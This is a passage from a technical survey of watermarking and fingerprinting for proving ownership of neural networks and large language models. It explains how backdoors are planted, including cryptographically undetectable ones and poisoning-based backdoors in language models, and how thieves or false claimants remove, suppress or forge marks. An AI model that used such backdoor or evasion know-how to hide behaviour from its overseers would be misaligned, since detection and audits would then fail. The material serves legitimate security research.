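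*On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tests a classifier trained to separate triggers from ordinary pictures. The triggers combine features of ordinary pictures, either visibly or invisibly. The classifier easily recognised the visible combinations. It also caught 77% of the invisible ones, but mistook 44% of the ordinary pictures for triggers. The paper concludes that a thief cannot pick out invisible triggers automatically, and a service that rejected that many normal queries would soon lose its customers.

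But the thief can judge a series of queries together. Among 100 ordinary pictures, the classifier would flag about 44, with a standard deviation of about 5 if its errors are independent. Among 100 invisible triggers, it would flag about 77. An owner who sends all the triggers from one account could therefore be easy to recognise, even though the classifier is unreliable for a single picture. Mixing the triggers with many ordinary queries, or spreading them over several accounts, would make the owner harder to recognise.

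Other detection methods use activations. Someone who trains a copy on a marked network's answers can record the last hidden layer's activations for each training picture and look for pictures whose activations do not fit their labels. Szyller and colleagues found this ineffective against *DAWN*. Earlier schemes often used triggers that lay together, far from the ordinary training data, but DAWN's triggers are the thief's own queries with false answers, so they have no common origin.

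Entangled triggers should also be harder to find in this way, because their activations overlap with those for ordinary pictures. However, the triggers of Jia and colleagues still carry a small pattern in the picture, and entanglement does not hide it from someone who inspects the queries.

Someone who has the weights but has never seen a trigger can also search for a pattern that the triggers share. Programs such as Neural Cleanse, written to find malicious backdoors, use gradients to look for a small change that makes the network assign many different pictures to the same class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the network may have a backdoor, and the change approximates the trigger pattern. This search suits marks whose triggers all have the same pattern and label, but is less suited to the 100 abstract images of Adi and colleagues, which have separately drawn labels and no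 common pattern.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

A better detector might succeed where each of these fails. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor and keeps the key, which lets it turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing an application, for instance the last digits of the amount.

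Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and builds the signature check into the network. If the signature is valid, the network overrides the original classifier's answer; otherwise, it returns that answer.

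An outsider who sends queries would have to forge a signature to tell a marked network from an unmarked one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient program can forge a signature, even after seeing valid examples. Someone with the weights also cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, but they may notice the mechanism that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it.

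The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The training program draws the lists g_i at random and then trains only the output weights w_i. The company interferes only with the random draw, choosing lists for which adding a secret key k to any input x shifts each product g_i · x by approximately a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2πt + π) = −cos(2πt), every cosine changes sign, and so does the network's answer.

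To detect the backdoor, an outsider would have to tell these lists from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They also construct a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of units that replace negative numbers with zero. The security of this second backdoor depends on how hard it is to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

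An owner could use either construction as a watermark, but each has a serious drawback against a thief with the file:

| | Signature check | Altered random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Any classifier | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights |
| Hidden from someone with queries | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden from someone with the weights | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| After the thief sees a trigger | Cannot make new ones | Can change the answer to any input |

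A thief who finds the signature check can remove it or use it to recognise the owner's queries. The altered draw stays hidden until the owner uses it, but comparing one trigger with the original input then reveals the key. The altered draw also requires an untrained layer, while deep networks normally train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. However, they prove that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer, at a similar size, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The signature backdoor can therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning.

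Owners add most trigger watermarks through labelled training examples instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made this way are detectable, since statistical tests on activations have found many of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the owner's training program can learn a rule for recognising triggers from a set of labelled examples, someone else with an equally large set of such examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. The owner therefore can't use labelled examples to teach the network a rule that is too hard for anyone else to learn from them.

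Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the backdoor and the outsider's reconstruction of its rule became reliable at the same time, but when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Similarly, a copy of a model protected by DAWN can memorise the false answers it has seen but, without the secret key, cannot learn which other queries DAWN would answer falsely.

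The proof assumes that the outsider already has representative examples of triggers, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. A thief who has the file can easily get the labels by running the network, so the hard part is obtaining the triggers. An owner who uses one visible pattern may reveal the whole rule while checking a suspect service. If the triggers are unrelated images with random labels, there is no general rule to learn, and the triggers the owner has not yet sent remain secret.

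## What does each kind of reading prove about ownership?

Suppose a company has put two marks into its photograph classifier, a set of triggers and a message in the weights. A rival then opens an online service that makes suspiciously similar mistakes. The company can send its triggers to the service the same day, and *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the operator need not know about the test. To read the message, however, the company needs the service's weights, which it can get only if the operator hands them over, a court orders their release, or the operator has already published them.

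Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, based a two-stage procedure on this difference in access. The owner first collects evidence with queries, then uses it to get access to the weights and read the second mark. Yan and colleagues describe the same order for later schemes that combine both kinds of mark, with law enforcement providing the access. The evidence from queries only has to be strong enough to justify inspecting the weights of a model whose holder may be innocent, not to settle the case.

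The queries can also be the less reliable test. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their marked networks for other tasks, the networks gave the owner's label to between 5% and 79% of the triggers, depending on the network and the task. The message inside the same networks was still at least 99.9% readable. An owner can therefore have strong evidence in the weights but lack the query results needed to justify asking to see them.

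### What the owner gives away

To prove ownership to anyone else, the owner has to show some evidence, which the thief may also see. The operator of a service can block a known trigger or train the network to give it another label. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) describes tests of an attack by a thief who knows how the owner makes triggers. The thief generates more triggers of the same kind, trains a copy of the network to put them all in one class, and uses that copy as a filter in front of the intact network. In many of the tests, the copy gave the owner's labels no more often than chance. The filter also blocks ordinary pictures that fall into the chosen class, which is about a tenth of the service's normal queries when there are ten classes.

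A matrix reveals even more. With Uchida's scheme, it tells the thief exactly which directions in the list of averaged weights, w, carry the message. The thief can compute

w′ = w − cXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw

Multiplying by X gives Xw′ = (1 − c)Xw, so any c above 1 reverses every bit. The change may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't alter the weights in directions the message doesn't use, and further training may repair the damage. A company that reveals X in open court to prove ownership could therefore be unable to use the same watermark as evidence in a later case.

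The simplest remedy is to show the key only to a trusted judge, but a single leak then ends the secrecy. Li and Wang instead let the owner reveal triggers in stages. The owner computes the last two of N codes from a secret key with a one-way hash function and works backwards:

u_n = g(u_(n+1), u_(n+2))

Here g is another hash function. Public rules turn each code into a picture and a label. The owner reveals the lowest-numbered codes first. Anyone can check that these codes are consistent with each other, but nobody can compute the next code from them.

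In Li and Wang's procedure, each new proof replaces one old trigger with a new one. This is enough to stop someone who sees a proof and presents it as their own, because the real owner can always reveal another code. It does not help much against a thief who has retrained the model to stop responding to the triggers already shown. The owner then needs an entirely new set for each proof, so the 50 triggers in Li and Wang's experiments would allow only five proofs of ten triggers each.

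### Proving the match without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the activation mark of DeepSigns. The claimant proves that reading the suspect network with the secret triggers and matrix gives the secret message, with an error rate within a public limit.

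Such proofs work with whole numbers, so Sheybani and colleagues scale and truncate decimals and replace the sigmoid function in the DeepSigns reading with a polynomial. They could have left the sigmoid out, since its output is at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least 0.

They measured the costs on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. One network was the digit classifier, and the other was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Each carried a 32-bit message in its first hidden layer:

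| | Digit classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Key for checking it | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking it | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The claimant makes the proof once, and anyone with the checking key can verify it. But these networks are very small, and a mark in a deeper layer would take more computation to prove. Even for the digit classifier, part of the first layer had to be calculated in advance because there wasn't enough memory.

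*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) says the proof reveals nothing about the trigger or the model except that the claim is valid. In Sheybani and colleagues' procedure, however, the suspect network is public and only the key is secret. The method therefore protects the owner's key after the weights have been disclosed, but it does not replace the court order.

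Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the claimant follows the protocol. This is a serious limitation, because the judge never sees the triggers, the matrix or the message. A claimant who invented all three after examining the suspect's weights could produce an equally valid proof.

### A key made after the fact

In the typical scheme, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the owner chooses a key and a message and fits the network to them. But someone else can start from the finished network and fit a key to it. This is called an ambiguity attack because two people then have working keys.

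With a free choice of matrix, this takes no skill. The four-weight example in an earlier section ended with w = (0.18, −0.03, 0.47, 0.11). Suppose a forger wants the first bit to be 1 and draws the random row (1, 2, −1, 0.5). Its projection is

0.18 − 0.06 − 0.47 + 0.06 ≈ −0.30

which gives a 0. The forger reverses the signs to get (−1, −2, 1, −0.5), and the projection becomes 0.30. For a 256-bit message, the forger has to reverse about 128 rows. The network stays the same, and the rows still look like random numbers.

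Fan and colleagues forged a matrix by training it with Uchida's watermark loss while keeping the network's weights fixed. Forging a 256-bit mark took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network. Both the real and the forged mark could be read without error, even after the network had been fine-tuned for another task.

Triggers are almost as easy to forge. Fan and colleagues took ordinary pictures, assigned them random labels, and added faint noise that they adjusted until the network gave those labels. This took 100 seconds and needed none of the original training data. The network gave the assigned label to every false trigger. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, it still did so for 27.8% of the false triggers and 25.0% of the real ones, so a judge could not identify the real set by how well it survived fine-tuning.

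A correct reading proves only that the key matches the network. The usual calculations of the probability of a chance match assume that the claimant chose the key first, but the reading provides no evidence of that.

### Passports

Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the network does its ordinary task equally well whichever key someone presents. Their solution is to make its performance depend on the key. They add "passport layers", which multiply each filter's output by a scale γ and add a shift β, where

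γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

W holds the filter's weights, ∗ stands for convolution, and P_γ and P_β make up the secret passport. A wrong passport gives wrong scales and shifts, so the network makes more mistakes. The sign of each γ also carries one bit of a message. To support an ownership claim, someone has to present a passport that makes the network work well.

On CIFAR-10, one network was 90.9% accurate with its real passport, compared with 91.1% for an unmarked network. With random passports, its accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. Forgers who had the training data and used it to adjust the scales reached at most 84% on this network and 70% on a second.

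In one version, every user needs the passport to run the network. In the two-stage version, users receive a network that runs without it, and the owner keeps the passport for a dispute. Training then has to make the network work with and without the passport and teach it the triggers, which took 127% to 153% longer than ordinary training.

Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that nobody can forge a passport, but it assumes that every false passport makes the network perform badly. Their experiments support this assumption only for the forgeries they tried. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes how an attacker who has the weights, but not the original passport, can construct a working substitute. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because a network can be accurate with quite different scales and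 shifts.

### Dated commitments and false claims

A more direct solution is to record when the claimant chose the key. The owner computes a cryptographic commitment and posts it on a dated public board. The commitment is a short code that hides the network, the triggers and the labels but ties the owner to them. In a dispute, the judge checks that the revealed key matches the commitment and compares dates. A forger who needs the finished network to make a key will have a later date than an owner who posted the commitment before releasing the network.

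This requires a trusted timestamping service, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a record from one. They also found that a dishonest accuser can prepare a successful claim before the accused network exists.

Adversarial examples that fool one network tend to fool others too, and the accuser exploits this. They first train a network on data similar to what a competitor is likely to use, plus a few other networks for comparison. They then alter ordinary pictures until all of these networks give the same wrong answers, and commit to the pictures and answers as "triggers". A network that someone else later trains for the same task will probably make many of the same mistakes.

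Liu and colleagues tried this on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ten classes from ImageNet, and on Amazon's Rekognition service, which analyses faces. The accuser's network had a different structure from the accused one. It also had different training data, as far as anyone could tell in Amazon's case. The table gives the share of false triggers that worked, with the threshold for a successful claim in brackets. The judge sets this threshold at the average match rate of a sample of independent networks and real copies.

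| Scheme the accuser claims to use | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | 94.3% (29.0%) | 72.6% (23.5%) | 68.4% (42.4%) |
| Entangled triggers (Jia and colleagues) | 69.3% (32.9%) | 87.6% (37.5%) | 68.0% (2.9%) |
| False answers (*DAWN*) | 69.3% (38.5%) | 87.6% (42.5%) | 68.0% (26.0%) |
| Triggers disguised by a trained encoder | 94.3% (61.5%) | 72.6% (65.0%) | 68.4% (55.5%) |

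Every claim in the table would succeed. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes, not counting the extra networks. The accuser didn't need a good network either, since one with 75% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 network with 86.3%. A stricter threshold, set at the lowest match rate of any real copy, stopped the *DAWN* claim on CIFAR-10 and the disguised-trigger claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the one on Rekognition. It would also help real thieves escape.

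Fingerprints have the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods.

The attack needs data resembling the accused network's training data, so a network trained on rare or private data may be safer. It also works only against marks read from a network's behaviour. Liu and colleagues did not test marks in the weights, which they considered too easy to remove. A matrix that really was chosen at random and has an early date should be hard to abuse, because an unrelated network would match a 256-bit message only about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

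Liu and colleagues discuss several countermeasures:

- The judge can train several independent networks and reject the claim if the triggers "prove" that all of them are stolen. An accuser who brings many cases could learn to avoid this check, so the judge should limit cases or charge for them. The check also depends on dated commitments. Without them, the accuser can make pictures that fool only the accused network.
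- The judge can choose the triggers, which removes the accuser's opportunity to cheat. For a watermark, however, the judge has to be involved before the owner releases each network, even though most will never be in a dispute.
- The operator can train a network to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of false triggers that worked from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and took 3 to 30 times as long. Even 32.5% is above the 29.0% needed for a claim under Adi and colleagues' scheme.
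- For *DAWN*, customers can sign their queries so that the accuser cannot alter them afterwards. An accuser could still find a customer willing to cooperate.

### Triggers in a cryptographic chain

In *ChainMarks*, Choi and colleagues take away the claimant's freedom to design pictures. The owner picks a secret seed K and computes the triggers in reverse order with a one-way function F:

B_L = F(K), and B_(i−1) = F(B_i)

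The triggers in ChainMarks look like random noise. Their labels are the digits of the owner's digital signature, written in base 10 for a network with ten classes. A hash function links each trigger to the next, so a forger who adjusts one trigger's pixels breaks the chain, and the hash has no useful gradient for restoring it. In the ChainMarks paper's tests, the forgery with added noise worked against four older trigger schemes but not against ChainMarks. The chain should also stop the accusers in Liu and colleagues' study, because they too need to alter their pictures.

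In the standard procedure, the owner gives the seed to a trusted third party. The owner can instead reveal only the first 20 triggers, B₁ to B₂₀, and keep the rest for later disputes. Choi and colleagues accept a claim if 14 of these 20 match. If the labels were random across ten classes, a claim would pass by chance about twice in 10 billion attempts.

They also accept 14 matches out of 100, which is much weaker evidence than they calculate. Their unmarked CIFAR-10 network put 99.6% of random inputs into a single class, so it matches about as many triggers as there are labels naming that class. They assume that exactly ten of the 100 labels name it, and put the chance of 14 matches at about 2 in a trillion. But the number varies between signatures, and about 12% of random signatures name a given class at least 14 times. Claimants with those signatures would pass the test on a network they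 had never marked.

A forger could also search for a favourable signature. If the labels come from a hash of the owner's name, as in the paper's example, trying about 40 million variations of the name should turn up one that gives 30 matches. Requiring 40 matches would raise the number of variations to more than 300 trillion. The owner could usually meet the higher threshold on CIFAR-10, where an average of 67 of the 100 triggers still worked after the attacks that Choi and colleagues tested.

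The chain does not show who marked the network first. A thief who has the file can train a second valid chain into it, and the stolen copy will then respond to both. Dated commitments would settle this. Without them, the judge could ask both sides for their earliest version. The owner's should contain only the owner's mark, while the thief's will contain both unless the thief has removed the owner's mark.

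### From a common origin to ownership

If the company committed to its keys before releasing the network, a judge checked the triggers on independent networks, and both readings succeed, the court has strong evidence that the rival's network descends from one that carried the company's marks. The court still has to decide whether the company had the right to the network and whether the rival lacked permission to use it. A licensed customer's copy contains the same marks as a stolen one, and a former employee could have marked and registered a copy before the company did.

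Training records could help show who made the network. Liu and colleagues discuss "proof-of-learning", in which the developer saves intermediate versions of the network along with the data used at each step, so that a judge can retrace the training. They point out that the method works only if the disputed network is identical to the final version, so even a small change by the thief defeats it. Later researchers forged such records with less work than the original training took.

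## How do the two approaches work in large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it picks one, often at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, so the owner needs a response that is easy to recognise in running text, whereas with a classifier the owner can simply compare labels. The large vocabulary helps because an unmarked model is very unlikely to produce a rare prearranged word by chance.

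Many developers also publish their models' weights. If someone publishes a suspected derivative, an owner with the key can download it and read any watermark in its weights without a court order. But users often fine-tune and quantise published models, and merge several models by combining their weights.

An owner with both files could also measure the distance between the two models' weights, without using a watermark. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared LLaMA2 7B with 14 other models this way. The average distance was between 115 and 145 for three unrelated models, and between 0.7 and 189 for eleven derivatives. They conclude that the method is not feasible, although classifying models with a distance below 100 as derivatives would have been correct for 13 of the 14. A more serious problem is that anyone can reorder a model's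 neurons, which increases the distance without changing the model's answers.

### A message in the middle layer

In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) write a message into the activations of a layer halfway through the model. In LLaMA-2 7B this is layer 16 of 32, which produces 4,096 activations for each token. The message is read from only the activations for the last token of a text, written r(x).

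The mark lies along certain directions, meaning weighted combinations of the 4,096 activations. The owner wants directions that matter to the model but that compression hardly disturbs, and finds them as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary texts and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to r(x). The average of ggᵀ is a matrix F. For a direction u, the number uᵀFu is large if a small shift along u strongly affects the model's predictions.
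2. Disturb the activations in three ways that imitate compression: project them onto a quarter as many dimensions, add noise, or set a tenth of them to zero. If e is the resulting change, the average of eeᵀ is a matrix C, and uᵀCu measures how much the disturbances move the activations along u.
3. Solve Fu = λCu. For each solution, λ = uᵀFu / uᵀCu.
4. Discard directions whose λ is more than 60% of the largest value or less than 0.01% of it. From the rest, keep the k directions with the highest λ.

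For example, a direction with a sensitivity of 8 and a disturbance of 2 has λ = 4. One with a sensitivity of 3 and a disturbance of 0.5 has λ = 6, so it ranks higher even though the model depends on it less. Step 4 removes the highest values because a mark there would damage the model.

The k directions form the columns of a matrix U. The reader subtracts the original model's average activations μ and computes

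z(x) = Uᵀ(r(x) − μ)

Each message bit has its own secret key b_j, a list of k numbers. The reader averages b_j · z(x) / ‖b_j‖ over a set of secret texts and takes the sign. To write the bit y_j, which is +1 or −1, the owner fine-tunes the model with the penalty

max(0, 5 − y_j b_j · z(x) / ‖b_j‖)

This term is zero once the projection has the right sign and a size of at least 5. Another term keeps z(x) close to its original value for ordinary texts.

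Like DeepSigns, the scheme is dynamic but needs white-box access, because reading the watermark requires the activations that the suspect model computes for the secret texts.

Ding and colleagues altered five marked models. The table shows the share of message bits that they still read correctly:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
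| LLaMA-3 8B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. All the percentages are multiples of 12.5, which suggests messages of eight bits. If so, random bits from an unmarked model would match at least five of the eight 36% of the time, so the 62.5% for LLaMA-3 is no evidence of a mark. Even all eight bits would match by chance once in 256 attempts on average.

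The size of the projections gives stronger evidence than their signs. Ding and colleagues multiply each projection by the intended bit and average the results into a score, which should be near zero for an unmarked model. For DeepSeek, they set the threshold at 0.57, for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The marked model scored 3.75 before any change, 1.66 after distillation and 0.66 after fine-tuning. Every bit was still correct after fine-tuning, but the score was only slightly above the threshold.

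The distillation results need more caution. Ding and colleagues chose k separately for each model, based on how much of the score survived this same attack. They chose 64 for Mistral; with 16, only 25% of its bits were correct after the attack. They also assume that the thief keeps the model's internal representations, which excludes a student model that is free to arrange its activations differently. Their results therefore do not contradict the finding that copying a network through its answers loses marks inside it.

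The effect on quality varied between the models. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.83 to 6.20 for LLaMA-3 but from 59.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 67.4% to 60.4%.

### Secret questions and prearranged answers

In language models, a secret text with a prearranged answer takes the place of Adi and colleagues' abstract images. Xu and colleagues used ten such texts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs and 50 ordinary examples, which takes less than a minute for a model with 13 billion weights.

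They marked 11 models this way and fine-tuned them further on ordinary data, as a user might. The models then gave the secret answer to between 32% and 78% of the triggers. Placing the jumble in a natural-sounding conversation and training only on the answer worked much better. Of 12 fine-tuned models, 11 gave the secret answer to every trigger and one to 75% of them. When the program picked tokens at random, as many services do, the average rates were between 87.5% and 100%.

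Ordinary inputs never produced the secret answer in that test, but inputs resembling the triggers sometimes did. The highest rate was 35.7%, for a version of LLaMA2 13B. This rate measures how easily an outsider could find the mark by chance, not how often owners would mistake an unmarked model for their own.

The operator of a service can easily notice a jumble of characters. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) instead uses natural questions with unlikely but plausible answers. The owner ranks the possible first tokens of the answer by probability, skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and picks at random from the next few. The model then completes the answer. Suppose the first five tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 3%. With a threshold of 80%, the owner skips the first two and might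 pick the fourth.

An unmarked copy of the same model would begin its answer with that token 5% of the time. If this were true for all 16 of an owner's questions and the answers were independent, the copy would match on eight or more about once in 3 million tests. The mark still depends on the host's cooperation. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that, in one test, a host who controls how the model picks its tokens could suppress all 16 responses with less than a 5% loss in utility.

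*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual triggers with a private vocabulary. A language model first uses an embedding table to convert each token into a list of numbers. The owner creates a second table of the same size, filled at random with −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and trains the model to answer the same instructions correctly with either table. The owner publishes the model and keeps the second table secret.

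To check a suspect model, the owner encodes a question with the private table. Training also teaches the model to answer 20 questions, such as what watermark it carries, with a fixed response containing a special marker. After fine-tuning for nine tasks, the marked Qwen3 8B model still gave this response every time. Five older trigger schemes on the same model succeeded between 11% and 100% of the time. The tests differed somewhat, because Song and colleagues embedded the older watermarks using each task's own data and describe later fine-tuning only for SAME.

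The owner can also ask new questions in the private encoding and see whether the model understands them. This test was much weaker:

| Task | Correct answers, private encoding | Correct answers, ordinary encoding | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 68.2% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Topic of a news story | 62.9% | 95.3% | 25% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 56.2% | 88.9% | 50% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 28.0% | 72.9% | 25% |

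On the last two tasks, the marked model did little better than guessing. An unmarked model got 0% of the film reviews right, because its answers to the private encoding were not valid labels. Song and colleagues did not report a false-positive rate for the 20 fixed questions.

A typical private entry is about 19 times as long as an ordinary one, so private inputs are far from anything the model normally receives. The two encodings produce increasingly similar activations in deeper layers, which should make private inputs harder to forget than other triggers this unusual. When Song and colleagues tried to erase the mark by training the model on mismatched answers, its ordinary and private answers got worse together and recovered together. The mark did not pass reliably to a smaller model trained on the marked model's answers.

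SAME is also an exception to the rule that checking for marks in the outputs requires only black-box access. The owner reads the output but has to feed numbers directly into the model, which an ordinary text service does not allow.

### Rare words and reasoning steps

Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, mark specialised models for medicine, finance and law without any training. The owner picks eight rare words and pairs each with a common word from the field. The rare word's row in the embedding table then becomes

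new row = (common word's row) / 1.5 + noise

This takes about 11 seconds, after which the model treats the rare word roughly like the common one. The owner sends pairs of texts that differ only in that word and checks whether the answers agree. For generated text, another model judges whether the two answers have similar meanings.

On six text-generation tasks, 85% to 93% of the pairs agreed in marked models. In unmarked models, 3% to 22% agreed, presumably because the word made little difference to the answer. One agreeing pair is therefore weak evidence of a watermark, but the owner has 80 pairs. In the worst case, about 17 of them would agree in an unmarked model and about 75 in the marked one.

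Cheng and colleagues also combined marked models with others, an attack that removes many backdoors. In the legal text model, 55% of the pairs still agreed, compared with 3% or less for two older trigger schemes, and the model did its task almost as well as before. Agreement was higher in the medical model (79%) and the financial model (66%), but both had become much worse at their tasks. In a separate test, a model distilled from a marked medical one scored above 70%. The triggers are real words that can appear in ordinary text, which may explain why the distilled model learned the association.

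Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, use the intermediate steps that many models write before an answer. Some tokens in these steps affect the answer more than others. In mathematics they are mostly digits. With activations h scaled to length 1 and a secret direction v, also of length 1, the owner trains the model to reduce

- ‖h − v‖² for the influential tokens, which turns their activations towards v
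- (h · v)² for other tokens, which keeps theirs at right angles to v

This mark is in the activations, but it also affects the network's output. The model's last step multiplies its activations by a table W to get a score for each possible next token. A small shift along v therefore changes the scores by approximately a multiple of Wv, so the owner can predict which tokens should become slightly more likely. The reader compares this prediction with the probabilities that the service returns for its 40 most likely tokens, after estimating and subtracting any general shift caused by fine-tuning or compression.

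Lu and colleagues set a threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 and detected the mark in every test of an unaltered model. The detection rate was still at least 99.5% after fine-tuning and 94.6% after quantisation. The method fails if the service returns only text or hides the reasoning steps.

### Marks that blur the line

The owner adds VertMark by editing the model's stored weights directly, but it is a dynamic watermark because the owner reads it from the model's answers. If the owner had the suspect model's file, they could instead read the same change statically by comparing the rare word's row with the common word's row.

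Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, go further and add random noise to the weights of one layer. Their purpose is to recognise text that the model wrote. The secret key ξ is the noise itself, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a text y written in reply to x, the owner uses the unmarked model to compute the gradient G of log p(y | x), which shows how to change the weights to make that text more likely. The test value is

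ψ = (ξ · G) / (σ‖G‖)

If the marked model wrote the text, G tends to point in the direction of the noise. If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, whoever wrote it. An owner who requires ψ to be at least 2.33 therefore has a false-positive rate of 1%.

For example, suppose ξ/σ is (1, −0.5, 0.8) for three weights and G is (2, −1, 2), which has length 3. Then ψ = (2 + 0.5 + 1.6) / 3 ≈ 1.37, which is not enough evidence of a watermark. Longer texts generally give stronger evidence.

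GaussMark is dynamic because the owner reads it from the model's output. It needs no trigger, and the model marks everything it writes, like a network that marks every picture. An owner who obtains the suspect's weights could also read the mark statically, much as Pagnotta and colleagues do, by subtracting the original weights and using the difference in place of G. For an exact copy with a million noisy weights, ψ would then be about 1,000, a far stronger reading than any short text could give.

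Many other text watermarks leave the model unchanged and alter only how the program picks tokens, so anyone who runs the weights with a different program produces text without the watermark. A developer can instead train the model to produce the same pattern by itself, which puts the watermark in the weights. This watermark is also dynamic because detection still relies on the text, but it bears on ownership only if the text came from a suspect model.

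Xu and colleagues' second variant is harder to classify. The owner changes only the embedding table and trains a small extra component, which stays secret. To check a suspect model, the owner combines its embedding table with the secret component and the rest of the owner's own model, then submits the triggers. The mark is best described as static because the only part of the suspect used in this test is a table of stored weights, even though reading the mark requires running a language model on secret inputs.

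| Scheme | What the reader takes from the suspect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Activations for secret texts | Dynamic, by activations |
| Xu and colleagues, first variant | Answers to triggers | Dynamic, by outputs |
| Xu and colleagues, second variant | Embedding table | Static |
| Song and colleagues | Answers to privately encoded questions | Dynamic, by outputs |
| Cheng and colleagues | Answers to pairs of texts | Dynamic, by outputs |
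| Lu and colleagues | Token probabilities during reasoning | Dynamic, by outputs |
| Block and colleagues | Any text of sufficient length | Dynamic, by outputs |

Xu and colleagues call their scheme a fingerprint, although the owner adds it to the model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for changes to multiple-choice questions that make the original model switch to an answer it had given a low probability, then checks whether the suspect model switches too. This works for models that are already public, when it is too late to add a watermark.

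### Comparing results for the two kinds

Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by testing their static and dynamic variants on the same 11 models with the same fine-tuning data. With the simple triggers, the static variant kept 100% of its responses in every model, compared with 32% to 78% for the dynamic one. The static variant had an advantage because fine-tuning usually changes the embedding table very little, and LoRA normally doesn't change it at all. The improved triggers removed most of the gap in the models where Xu and colleagues tried them.

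Ding and colleagues' comparison table is weak evidence for their claim that their mark resists distillation better than earlier methods, including EmMark, which edits selected weights. The table gives only the quality of the models before and after distillation, and does not show whether anyone could still read EmMark's message.

Lu and colleagues report a detection rate of 0% for Xu and colleagues' scheme on four unattacked models, at the same threshold where their own scheme reached 100%. With the improved triggers, Xu and colleagues had obtained rates of 75% or more even after fine-tuning. The scheme scored no better than chance on any of the unattacked models, which suggests that Lu and colleagues did not reproduce it properly, so their result is weak evidence against the scheme.

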